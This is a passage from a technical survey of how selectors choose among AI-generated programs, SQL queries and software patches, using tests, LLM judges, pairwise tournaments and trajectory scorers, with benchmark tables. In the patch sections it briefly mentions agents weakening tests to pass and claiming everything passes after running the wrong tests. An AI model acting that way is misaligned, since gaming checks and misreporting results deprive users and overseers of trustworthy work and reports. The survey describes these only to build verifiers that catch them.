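When the programs can be run, a selector can use both test results and a scorer, but adding more signals does not always help. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring* combined the share of tests passed with two measures of code structure and a model's rating of code quality. Choosing by the tests alone did better for both generators and at every difficulty level. A quality rating may add little information about correctness, and it can outweigh a test that has found a real bug.

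Yang and colleagues obtained a gain by using a judge of correctness instead. For each Verilog problem, nine models wrote ten programs each, and the method, EAHC, chose as follows:

1. A model reads the description, looks up similar examples and writes five testbenches, which are programs that send signals to a circuit and check its response.
2. The system runs every candidate and groups those that pass and fail the same tests.
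3. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters reads each candidate without seeing any test results. It gives three verdicts, and the score is the share that say "yes".
4. Each group receives 0.6 times the share of tests passed plus 0.4 times the highest judge score in the group.
5. The selector returns the program with the highest judge score from the best group.

Yang and colleagues trained the judge on about 47,000 analyses written by two larger models. They kept an analysis only if its verdict matched the result of running the program.

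The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the nine models:

| Method | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| Generated tests only | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Judge only | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| Judge that sees the test results | 60.6 | 63.7 |
| Separate judgements, then combined | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| Oracle | 71.3 | 77.8 |

The combination closed 64% and 61% of the gap between greedy decoding and the oracle. It ranked first in 15 of 18 comparisons. In the other three, all with strong generators, a version of CodeT with tests from GPT-5 ranked first.

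Showing the test results to the judge lowered its accuracy on VerilogEval-v2 and raised it only slightly on ResBench. The judge tended to approve any program that passed and reject any that failed, even when the tests had missed a bug or were themselves wrong. *BigCodeArena* (2025) found a similar drop when reward models predicted which of two programs people would prefer. The accuracy of InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8% when it was given the programs' output.

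The argument for separate judgements is that tests always miss the same behaviour, while the judge's errors vary from one program to the next. In one example, two counters produced identical signals, but the judge praised one and criticised the other for possible timing problems. Among pairs of candidates that passed every official test, the scores differed in 15% of cases on VerilogEval-v2 and 27% on ResBench. Even identical code sometimes received different scores. Giving each group of candidates that behave alike a single score prevents these differences from deciding between them.

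Yang and colleagues support this with information theory. Suppose a judge forms a verdict R and then revises it after seeing the test results E. The revised verdict is a function of R and E, so together with E it cannot contain more information about correctness than R and E do. The theorem does not cover a judge that uses test results to investigate further, for example by tracing why a program failed. The experiment is also limited because the judge was trained without test results and received them only in its prompt. A judge trained to discount unreliable tests might do better.

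Keeping the signals separate also protects correct programs from bad tests. On VerilogEval-v2, the generated tests accepted 12.8% of the wrong programs but rejected 47.3% of the correct ones. Filtering by these tests would have discarded those correct programs, while a weighted score that includes the test results would lower their scores without eliminating them.

The tests and the judge can still make the same mistake, since both start from the same description. In pools with both correct and wrong programs, both chose a wrong program 16.1% of the time, compared with 9.4% if their errors were independent. Some of the excess comes from problems that are hard for both. The worst cases were state machines, which are circuits that move between a fixed set of states. Their descriptions often leave out details such as which signal level resets the circuit.

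## Pairwise comparison and tournaments

A comparator is a model that reads two candidate programs for the same task and picks the better one. A selector can combine many of these choices into a tournament and return the winner. The comparator does not have to run the programs, although the strongest versions use program outputs.

### Why two candidates can be easier to judge than one

To approve a single program, a judge has to rule out errors anywhere in it, whereas to compare two programs for the same task, it often only has to decide which is right in the few places where they differ. Leniency also does less harm in a comparison because it favours both programs. But the judge picks a winner even when both programs are wrong.

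Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, compared rating answers one at a time with comparing them in pairs on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school maths problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, judged up to eight answers per problem. When it rated answers one at a time, the share of problems with a tie for the top rating rose from 56% with two answers to 93% with eight. With eight answers, a random pick was right 49.1% of the time, the top-rated answer 62.8%, a majority vote 66.9%, the winner of pairwise comparisons 75.5% and the oracle 83.6%. A finer rating scale would produce fewer ties, so the result partly reflects how coarse the ratings were.

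### Tournament formats and what they cost

In a knockout, the winner of each match goes on to the next round. In a round-robin, every candidate meets every other, and the one with the most wins, called the Copeland winner, wins the tournament. A double round-robin compares each pair in both orders. Listwise selection puts all the candidates into one prompt and asks the model for the best.

| Format | Comparisons for n candidates | n = 8 | n = 64 |
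|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 63 |
| Round-robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 |
| Double round-robin | n(n − 1) | 56 | 4,032 |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Errors accumulate over the rounds of a knockout tournament. Suppose a comparator prefers a correct program to a wrong one 70% of the time and picks at random between two wrong ones. If exactly one of eight programs is correct, it has to win three matches, and its chance of doing so is 0.7³, or 34%. Taking the majority of five independent votes per match raises its chance of winning each match to 84% and the tournament to 59%, but requires 35 comparisons in total.

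Comparing every pair in a round-robin is not necessarily more accurate than running a knockout. With four programs, one of them correct, and a judge that prefers the correct program to an incorrect one 70% of the time, a knockout and a round-robin with random tie-breaks both return the correct program with probability 0.7², or 49%, but the round-robin needs six comparisons and the knockout three. However, a round-robin does not depend on the draw, and it ranks all the programs, which is useful when the selector can submit several.

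The order of the candidates in the prompt can change the verdict. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed an open model pairs of LiveCodeBench programs in both orders, the verdicts agreed for only 70% of the pairs. Their selector counts a win only if the same candidate wins in both orders, and treats everything else as a tie. Randomising the order instead turns the systematic bias into noise. In a listwise prompt, models tend to overlook candidates in the middle. Trying every order is impractical there, because n candidates have n! orders.

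Clustering the programs by behaviour first avoids most of the comparisons, because one program can represent each cluster. The number of comparisons then depends on the number of clusters.

Listwise selection takes the least compute of these formats, but its gains can be small. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) had five open models each write three answers and choose among them in one further call. They compared this with self-revision and debate on programming, chess and mathematics, giving every method the same budget for tuning its prompts. Averaged over the models, the largest gain of any method on any benchmark was 4.6 percentage points over a single call with a tuned prompt, at roughly two to four times the tokens of a plain call. The gains varied a lot between models and did not grow with problem difficulty. A pool of only three answers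 limits how much a selector can gain, though.

### GenCluster at the informatics olympiad

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, ran a much larger tournament. Their system, GenCluster, worked on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into 39 subtasks. A contestant may make 50 submissions per problem, and the best score on each subtask counts. For each subtask, GenCluster does the following:

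1. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, writes 5,000 programs in C++. The system drops those that do not compile.
2. The model writes 100 input generators and 100 validators. The system keeps an input if at least 75% of the validators accept it, and collects 100 inputs.
3. The system runs every program on these inputs and groups programs with identical outputs. It removes any cluster with an empty output, for instance after a crash.
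4. The program with the longest reasoning represents its cluster. Each cluster plays ten matches against random opponents, with the same model as judge and the two programs in random order.
5. The system ranks the clusters by wins and submits one program from each in turn, starting with the highest-ranked. Once a subtask has its full score, the system moves to the next one.

With ten matches per cluster, the total number of matches grows in proportion to the number of clusters, whereas in a full round-robin it grows with the square. A single match per cluster gave a clearly lower score, and the gains levelled off after about ten.

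The table gives the total score out of 600 for several ways of choosing the submissions from the same programs:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random programs | 300.10 |
| Programs with the longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Clusters ranked by size | 299.87 |
| Clusters ranked by how common their outputs are | 314.22 |
| Tournament with random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament ranked by average rating from 0 to 10 | 441.11 |
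| Full GenCluster | 446.75 |

The full method scored high enough for a gold medal and would have placed 26th in the contest. Ranking clusters by size did no better than random choice, as expected on problems where the correct behaviour is rarely the most common. Ranking them by average rating did nearly as well as counting wins. The judge saw two programs at a time in both versions, so most of the benefit probably comes from seeing them together, whether the judge gives ratings or picks a winner.

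The choice of representative made a 40-point difference, which is surprising because all the programs in a cluster gave the same outputs on 100 inputs. Either the clusters still mixed correct and incorrect programs, or the judge's choices depended on how a program was written. Samadi and colleagues warn that such judgements can depend on code style or length. Choosing by reasoning length helped only within a cluster, and on its own it scored lower than random choice. The contest has only six problems, and the results with 5,000 programs come from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little.

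Like AlphaCode's solve rates with ten submissions, these scores are not comparable with the success rate of a single choice made without feedback. The contest scores each submission, so the system can keep submitting after a failure, and the ranking only has to place a correct program near the top. The best program was in one of the 50 highest-ranked clusters for 35 of the 39 subtasks, but this was not always enough because the subtasks of a problem share its 50 submissions.

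GenCluster's score rose from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. The best score possible with unlimited submissions rose faster, so the gap widened as the pool grew. Writing the programs and running the tournament each used about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program.

### What repetition can do for a weak comparator

Sunkaraneni and colleagues explain when repeated comparisons can succeed. They distinguish coverage, which the oracle score measures, from identifiability, which means that the available evidence separates a correct candidate from the others. High coverage does not guarantee identifiability.

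Suppose a task description has two possible readings and nothing in it favours either. The pool may hold programs for both, and a larger pool will hold more of both. A comparator choosing between a program for each reading has the same evidence whichever reading the user intended, so it chooses the first program with the same probability in either case. If it is right more than half the time under one reading, it is right less than half the time under the other. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the selector cannot recognise an incorrect candidate even when almost all the others are correct. Only further information can help, such as a test, a constraint or the surrounding code.

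When the comparator does have some information, repetition can amplify it. Let s be its edge, so that it prefers the correct candidate of a pair with probability at least 1/2 + s. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, the majority of r independent votes is wrong with probability at most

e^(−2rs²)

One edge measured on software patches was 0.09, so the comparator was right 59% of the time, counting a tie as half. To reduce the error on one pair to 5%, the formula requires r = ln(20) / (2 × 0.09²), or about 185 votes. The formula is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 80. The formula gives 47 votes for the edge of 0.18 measured on LiveCodeBench and 10 for the edge of 0.40 measured on mathematics.

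Selecting a correct candidate from a pool requires the correct ones to beat every wrong one. The bound in the paper multiplies the error by k² for k candidates. With eight candidates and an edge of 0.09, this works out to about 440 votes on each of 28 pairs, or more than 12,000 comparisons.

Even that many votes would help only if they were independent and the edge held for every pair. Votes from one model share the same weights and prompt, and often the same misreading. In the extreme case, a comparator with an average edge of 0.09 might always be right on 59% of the pairs and always wrong on the other 41%, so a thousand votes would be no better than one. Using different models or different evidence might make the votes less correlated, whereas repeating the same question mostly removes random error.

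### Results on SWE-bench Verified

For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, Sunkaraneni and colleagues drew eight patches from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model working as an agent. The selector worked as follows:

1. A judge reads the issue and one patch, and says whether the patch resolves the issue. It does this five times per patch, and the selector drops patches that never get a "yes".
2. A comparator reads the issue and two patches. It states what is probably wrong, lists what each patch changes, checks for side effects, and names a winner or declares a tie.
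3. The patch with the most wins is the selector's choice.

One attempt resolved 67.0% of the issues, the selector 76.4% and the oracle 79.0%, so the selector recovered 78% of the gap between one attempt and the oracle. The 67.0% comes from a separate run. A random patch from the pool resolved 68.4%, and with that baseline the recovery is about 75%. Of the 118 issues that the selector left unresolved, 105 had no correct patch in the pool, and 13 had one that the selector didn't choose. Drawing 16 patches instead of 8 raised the oracle's score only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

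The next table compares formats on the same pools, without the yes-or-no judge. The costs are estimates based on measured token use:

| Format | Comparator calls per issue | Issues resolved | Added cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates only, three votes per pair | 9 | 72.5% | $0.02 |
| Knockout, three votes per match | 20 | 75.2% | $0.05 |
| Round-robin, one vote per pair | 26 | 75.5% | $0.07 |
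| Round-robin, three votes | 78 | 76.2% | $0.21 |
| Round-robin, five votes | 131 | 76.2% | $0.34 |
| Round-robin, fifteen votes | 368 | 75.9% | $0.96 |

Accuracy stopped rising after three votes per pair, as one would expect if the remaining errors are the same from vote to vote. The tournament also cost little compared with the $0.90 spent generating the patches, because the agent reads large parts of a project and the judge reads only the issue and two patches. On the mathematics problems, by contrast, judging used 98% of the tokens.

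Selection worked less well with other generators. In this table, the comparator cast three votes per pair, without the yes-or-no judge. The simple rule chose the patch whose text was most similar to the others for SWE-bench, and filtered programs using the public tests for LiveCodeBench.

| Benchmark and generator | Random pick | Simple rule | Tournament | Oracle | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
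| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 79.0 | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.8 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 76.6 | 58% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 74.8 | 27% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-35B | 70.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 46% |

On the Gemma pool, the tournament did worse than both text similarity and returning the shortest patch (62.8%). Choosing the shortest patch is not reliable, however, as it scored 29.4% on the Qwen3.6-35B pool. On LiveCodeBench, the tournament only matched the public tests, which take almost no compute to run.

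A comparator can also reduce accuracy. On CommonGen, where the task is to write a sentence containing a given set of words, choosing by comparison lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. The comparator may have chosen sentences that read well over sentences with all the words. On Blocksworld, a set of planning puzzles, an exact checker raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%. The tournament did equally well but used six times as many tokens.

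Giving a comparator more information can help when adding votes does not. In a separate test on the Qwen3.6-27B pool, the same model acted as judge. When it was given only the issue and the patches, its edge was 0.04 and the selector resolved 67.0% of the issues. When it also had access to the project's code, its edge rose to 0.09 and the selector resolved 69.6% from the same patches, which raised gap recovery from 24% to 40%.

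### Comparing outputs instead of source code

Another way to give the comparator better evidence is to run the programs and show it their outputs, as LLMCodeChoice does.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *ExPairT-LLM*, built a selector on this idea. It asks a language model two kinds of question. A pairwise membership query gives the task, some inputs and two lists of outputs, and asks which list fits the task better. A pairwise equivalence query gives two programs and asks whether they always behave alike. If the model's answer is no, it has to supply an input that separates them. The selector then repeats these steps:

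1. It runs the candidates on a few inputs and clusters them by their outputs.
2. The clusters play a round-robin of membership queries, and the one with the most wins survives.
3. The selector uses equivalence queries to compare one program from that cluster with each of the others.
4. If the model supplies an input that separates two of them, the selector runs both to confirm it, splits the cluster on that input and returns to step 2. Otherwise it returns the program.

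Suppose the task is to return the length of a string, and the first input is "Banana". One program returns `len(s)` and another always returns 6, so both are in the winning cluster. The equivalence query might produce "Apple", on which the programs return 5 and 6, and another membership query then decides between them.

The table gives results for pools of 25 programs from Codex, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the judge. As in B4's experiments, every pool contained both correct and wrong programs, so an oracle would score 100%.

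| Benchmark | Single program | CodeT | B4 | ExPairT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38.7 | 74.1 | 80.5 | 91.3 |
| MBPP | 54.6 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| APPS | 25.8 | 50.2 | 54.3 | 81.4 |

The lead over B4 ranged from zero on MBPP to 27 points on the harder APPS problems. Part of the lead may come from the judge, because o1-mini is much stronger than Codex, and the tests for CodeT and B4 came from an earlier study. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also ran the method with one model in every role. On LiveCodeBench, with ten candidates per problem, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 95.8% for o1-mini and from 55.7% to 88.4% for DeepSeek-R1.

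Most of the gain came from the membership queries. Accuracy on HumanEval fell by an average of 24.6 points when the selector returned the largest cluster instead of the tournament winner, and by 7.7 points without the equivalence queries. The method averaged about 26 queries per problem because most pools formed only a few clusters.

In membership queries on HumanEval, o1-mini was right 87% of the time for programs from CodeLlama and 96% for programs from DeepSeek-Coder, a far larger edge than those measured on patches. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen derive a lower bound on the tournament's success by assuming that the answers are independent, because each query is a separate call with no memory of the others. But separate calls can repeat the same misreading of the task, as repeated votes can. The selector also never returns to an eliminated cluster, so a correct program that loses the first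 round cannot be selected. Because the method relies on outputs, it suits functions that always return the same value for the same input, not programs that change files or use random numbers.

S*, another selector from 2025, works similarly. For each pair of clusters, a language model writes inputs intended to distinguish two programs, the system runs both, and the model uses the results to choose between them.

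### Choosing between database queries

Database questions suit pairwise comparison because a judge can see both queries and the tables they return. *JudgeSQL* (Bai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that random choice and simple rules can fall 10 to 20 points or more short of the oracle on BIRD. In one example, the question is what percentage of the card sets with a Japanese translation are available only without foil. The first query joined a table it did not need, counted sets many times over and returned 153.9%. The second returned 11.6%. A judge that sees both results can notice that the first is impossible, because a share of a total cannot exceed 100%.

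CHASE-SQL introduced the double round-robin to this task. A trained model compares the queries in pairs, and the query with the most wins becomes the answer. In JudgeSQL, Bai and colleagues later changed both the judge and the tournament. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 200 written comparisons from GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning on further pairs, with a reward for each correct verdict in the right format. On pairs of queries from the same base model, this raised the judge's accuracy from 71.3% to 82.6%. On queries from a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy was lower, rising from 62.9% to 75.9%, which suggests that a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

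Their tournament groups the queries by result, has one query from each group play a double round-robin, and gives each group the score

queries in the group × matches won

Suppose five queries return result A, two return B and one returns C. B wins all four of its matches, and A wins only its two against C. Multiplying each result's wins by the number of queries that returned it gives A 10 and B 8, so the selector picks A even though the judge preferred B both times they met. The weighting protects against a poor judge but brings back some of the weakness of voting.

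The table shows execution accuracy on BIRD with eight queries per question. Voting scored 62.4% for the 7B generator and 67.7% for the 32B one.

| Tournament | 7B generator, untrained judge | 7B generator, trained judge | 32B generator, untrained judge | 32B generator, trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, wins only | 60.8 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 69.8 |
| All queries, as in CHASE-SQL | 63.3 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
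| Groups, wins × size | 65.0 | 67.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |

With the untrained judge, counting only wins did worse than voting. The weighting added 2.6 to 4.2 points with that judge, but only 0.5 to 1 point with the trained one. Grouping also reduced the number of judgements. With 64 queries from the 7B model, CHASE-SQL's format needed an average of 876.4 judgements per question, while the weighted format needed 48.6. A full double round-robin would need 4,032. CHASE-SQL's format probably needed fewer because it doesn't compare queries that have the same result.

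Agentar-Scale-SQL (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines a tournament with a more varied pool of candidates. It draws 17 queries per question, nine from general models given worked examples and eight from a model trained for SQL. It repairs faulty queries and groups them by result, and a trained 32-billion-parameter judge then compares the groups in a round-robin. On BIRD's development questions, combining the two sources raised the oracle's score to 84.29%, from 81.36% for the better source alone. Voting scored 73.08% and the tournament 74.90%, so the tournament closed 1.8 points, or 16%, of the 11.2-point gap between voting and the oracle.

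CHASE-SQL also scored 74.90% on the same questions, and XiYan-SQL, which uses listwise selection, scored 73.34%. These scores are for whole systems with different generators, so they do not show which selector is better. DPC recalculates the answer in Python instead of relying on a judge's preference.

Jeong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Training with Memory*, compared the formats on the same pools and proposed a listwise selector, MAP-SQL, that needs no further training. It works in four steps:

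1. Beforehand, a model turns each training question and its correct query into a short note on how the wording relates to the tables, operations and output.
2. For a new question, the system finds the notes on similar questions and adds them to the prompt.
3. The model ranks the candidates in windows of eight, starting from a list that places the most common results first.
4. The system repeats this with the queries shuffled within each result group and averages the ranks. If the lead of the top query is uncertain, a scorer breaks the tie.

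Starting with the most common results uses the vote as a first guess, and shuffling only within groups preserves it. The table gives results on BIRD for queries from Agentar-Scale-SQL's generator:

| Selector | Accuracy, 8 queries | Accuracy, 32 queries | Calls per question, 32 queries | Input tokens per question, 32 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 71.4 | 70.9 | none | none |
| Scorer | 71.5 | 71.7 | 32 | 67,299 |
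| Pairwise comparison | 71.3 | 71.1 | 130 | 309,564 |
| Listwise with notes | 72.2 | 72.8 | 4.7 | 22,190 |
| Full MAP-SQL | 72.6 | 73.1 | 19 | 98,234 |

Pairwise comparison used the most tokens and did no better than voting. Its judge had no special training, and the untrained judge in JudgeSQL also scored low. Listwise selection with notes beat it by 1.7 points on 32 queries, using about a fourteenth of the tokens. But only the listwise prompt contained notes from solved questions, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information rather than the format, just as the patch comparator improved when it gained access to the project's code.

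## Choosing among patches to real software projects

A patch is a set of edits to a project's files. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, an agent reads the report, searches the code, runs commands and edits files, often over dozens of steps, before it submits a patch. Two patches for the same issue may change different files and have no function in common, so a selector can't simply give both the same inputs and compare the outputs. Running the project takes time and requires a working environment with the right library versions. A patch can also fix the reported bug but break something else.

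In return, the selector has more evidence. It can run the project's existing tests and read both the surrounding code and the agent's trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, commands and results. But it lacks a test that exposes the bug. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, point out that the older repair benchmark Defects4J supplies such tests, whereas developers usually have none when a bug report arrives.

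### Existing tests and reproduction tests

The project's own tests can show whether a patch breaks something. Agentless, a repair system from 2024, records which tests pass before the edit, asks a language model which of them relate to the edited code, and rejects any patch that makes one of those fail. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, a survey of 242 papers, note that an irrelevant test can eliminate a correct patch, and that if the model overlooks a relevant test, a patch that breaks it goes undetected.

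Existing tests usually don't show much about whether a patch fixed the bug, because they usually passed while the bug was there. The selector therefore needs a reproduction test, which fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed. Agentless asks the model to write one and keeps it only if it fails on the original code. AssertFlip has the model write a test that passes on the buggy code, then reverses the assertion so that the test fails.

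A generated test can fail on the original code for the wrong reason. Suppose a bug report describes a date parser that crashes on 29 February, and the test crashes because it passes a number where the parser expects text. The test fails before the patch, as required, but also fails after every correct patch. Reproduction methods still solve only 49% of SWT-bench Verified, a benchmark for writing tests that reproduce reported bugs.

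CodeMonkeys (2025) has an agent write a test script alongside each patch. It uses these tests to narrow the pool, and a model then chooses among the remaining patches, running further tests to tell them apart. The system resolved 57.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. When the same selector chose among patches from several leading systems, it resolved 66.2%, more than the best of those systems did alone.

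### Similarity, reference patches and checklists

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, compared five sources of evidence on the same patches. Two open models each made 16 attempts at every issue in SWE-bench Verified, and each selector then chose one patch per issue:

- Self-consistency returns the patch whose text is most similar, on average, to the other 15.
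- The patch classifier has GPT-5 read the issue and one patch, and give a score from 0 to 1.
- For generated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project and writes a test file, and the selector runs every patch against it.
- For patch similarity, Sonnet 4.5 writes its own fix, and GPT-5 rates how close each candidate comes to it.
- For agentic rubrics, Sonnet 4.5 explores the project and writes a checklist, and GPT-5 marks each patch against every item.

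The table gives the percentage of issues resolved, with gap recovery in brackets:

| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Self-consistency | 33.2 (37%) | 47.6 (31%) |
| Patch classifier | 37.1 (50%) | 50.2 (41%) |
| Generated tests | 33.6 (38%) | 49.0 (36%) |
| Patch similarity | 35.0 (43%) | 49.6 (38%) |
| Agentic rubrics | 40.6 (63%) | 54.2 (56%) |
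| Oracle | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Generated tests did barely better than comparing the patches' text. A generated test file has to run in the project's environment and distinguish between the candidates. A similarity rating can give a correct patch a low score because it solves the problem differently. The checklist avoids both problems because it describes what should be true of a good patch, and the judge can apply it without running anything.

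The checklist covers four areas: whether the edits are confined to the right places, whether they meet the requirements in the issue, whether the patch avoids cheating (such as weakening a test), and whether the code should behave correctly when it runs. Each item i has a weight w(i) of 1, 2 or 3, and the judge gives it a mark s(i) of 0 or 1. The patch's score is

Σ w(i) · s(i) / Σ w(i)

A patch that satisfies items of weight 3 and 1 but fails one of weight 2 scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

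The items are more concrete when the model can explore the project. For an issue about comparison operators in a parser, the items Sonnet 4.5 wrote without access to the code required changes to the code that handles those operators. With access, they named the class and the method that the patch should add. Without access, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on Qwen3-32B's patches, to slightly below that of the patch classifier, and by 1.4 points on Qwen3-Coder's.

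Much of the benefit comes from having a strong model write the checklist. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists for its own patches, accuracy was about 45%, below the 47.6% from text similarity. Anyone who can use Sonnet 4.5 to write checklists could also ask it for the patch. The method makes more sense when the checklists are used to train a smaller model, or when many attempts share the cost of one checklist. At 16 attempts, writing and applying a checklist cost $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for generated tests and $0.74 for a reference patch.

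Some of the remaining gap to the oracle may not reflect bad choices, because a patch can pass the hidden tests and still be flawed. One patch for Matplotlib, a plotting library, stopped a crash by returning an empty box whenever the object that does the drawing was missing. It passed all the hidden tests but scored low on the checklist. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to review patches like this one, which passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed checklist items as useful criticism, often about a missed root cause or edge case, and the other 46% as of little use, for example because they required one particular fix.

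### Scorers that read the agent's trajectory

A scorer can read more than the patch. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to read an agent's entire trajectory and answer YES if the issue is resolved and NO if it is not. The score is the share of probability that goes to YES:

p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

The scorer was trained on trajectories from Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 models, labeled by running tests. Using it to choose among up to 32 attempts per issue raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

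Scorers trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally improved as the pool of attempts grew, but some trained on fewer than 5,000 got worse. Shum and colleagues attribute this decline to unfamiliar trajectories in the larger pools. Scorers for short programs sometimes get worse with larger pools too.

A scorer can also improve selection without reliably indicating whether a given patch is correct. Shum and colleagues compared two scorers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. One reliably separated correct from incorrect trajectories, while the other often gave correct ones low scores and incorrect ones high scores. When they used the second scorer for reinforcement learning rewards, training collapsed. Developers deciding whether to merge a patch also need scores that mean the same thing from one issue to the next.

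Predicting details of the test run seems to help. The scorer in *SWE-World* (2026) writes an expected test report before giving its verdict. With eight attempts per issue, it raised accuracy from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier scorers reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. Part of that lead may come from training data that resembled the attempts more closely than the earlier scorers' data did.

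Trajectories can also mislead a judge. Raghavendra and colleagues showed their judges only the issue, the final patch and the checklist or other artifact, because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can sway the verdict. For example, an agent may announce that everything passes after running the wrong tests. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) presents RETRACE, which does use the trajectory but hides the original issue, so that the model can't simply read the intended fix into the code. The model works out from the patch and the trajectory which problem the patch solves, and a mismatch between that problem and the real issue is evidence against the patch.

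Scoring can also happen before the patch is finished. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to score single actions while the agent works. If the next action scores poorly, the agent proposes alternatives and takes the best one. This changes which patches the agent produces, so it can reduce generation failures as well as selection failures.

### Tests and a scorer together

R2E-Gym, a training environment and selection method from 2025, combines both kinds of evidence. Its developers found that tests often failed to distinguish between patches, while scorers tended to react to style. Each method alone levelled off at about 42% to 43% on SWE-bench Verified, and the combination reached 51%. DeepSWE, a later open agent, uses the same four stages:

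1. A scorer reads every trajectory, and the selector keeps the better half.
2. The project's existing tests remove patches that break something.
3. Generated tests narrow the pool further.
4. The selector returns the surviving patch with the highest score from stage 1.

Stage 1 uses many tokens because the scorer has to reread every trajectory, and DeepSWE's trajectories average about 50,000 tokens each. With 16 attempts per issue, selection uses about 1,050,000 tokens, more than the 850,000 the agent used to write the patches.

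Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, replace stage 1 with information that the agent's model has already computed. As a model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called hidden states. LatentSift averages these separately for the agent's reasoning, its commands and edits, and the results it gets back. It then looks up the most similar states in a collection from 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful training trajectories. For each step, it computes

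margin = distance to the nearest failure − distance to the nearest success

A positive margin means the step looks more like past successes. Later steps count more. A patch's rank is the lowest of its three ranks for reasoning, actions and results. The filter averages this rank with one from a small trained scorer that reads the same hidden states, then keeps the top half. The large scorer reads only the patches that survive the tests, usually about four.

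The table compares the two versions with 16 attempts per issue:

| Agent's model | Resolved, original | Resolved, LatentSift | Selection tokens, original | Selection tokens, LatentSift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.3% | 60.1% | 1,035,000 | 392,000 |
| R2EGym-32B | 46.6% | 47.7% | 600,000 | 305,000 |
| R2EGym-14B | 43.3% | 43.0% | 575,000 | 291,000 |
| CWM | 54.2% | 54.2% | 930,000 | 467,000 |

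Accuracy barely changed, since one percentage point is only about five issues, but the token savings were large. Among issues with at least one correct patch from DeepSWE-Preview, LatentSift kept a correct one 97.7% of the time and the large scorer 97.4%, but discarding half the patches at random still kept one 93.2% of the time. Most of those pools must have held several correct patches, which makes the filter's task easier. For R2EGym-32B, keeping the trajectories with the fewest steps worked almost as well as LatentSift (47.6%), though it did worse for DeepSWE-Preview (58.4%).

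Resemblance to failures was more informative than resemblance to successes. For DeepSWE-Preview, using only the distance to past failures gave 59.9%, while using only the distance to past successes gave 58.1%. The method needs access to the model's hidden states, so people who use closed models through a paid service can't apply it.

### Using all of a judge's score probabilities

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ties that short rating scales cause by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge gives one patch a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 3. A standard judge keeps only the most likely rating, so both patches receive a 5. The weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.1.

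Kwok and colleagues use a scale of 20 levels and average over repeated judgements and separate criteria:

R = (1 / CK) Σ Σ Σ p(g) · g, summed over C criteria, K repetitions and all levels g

For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs contain errors. The method needs no training, but the judge must expose its probabilities. If it doesn't, as with GPT-5.5, it can write the analysis, and a second model that does expose its probabilities can read the analysis and supply them.

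In one example, two agents had to speed up a database query, and only one properly checked that the results stayed the same. Over 100 repetitions, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale scored the correct solution higher 12 times and gave the two equal scores 88 times. With those ties broken at random, it would pick the correct solution about 56 times. Averaging over the same five levels picked it 69 times, and averaging over 20 levels picked it 77 times.

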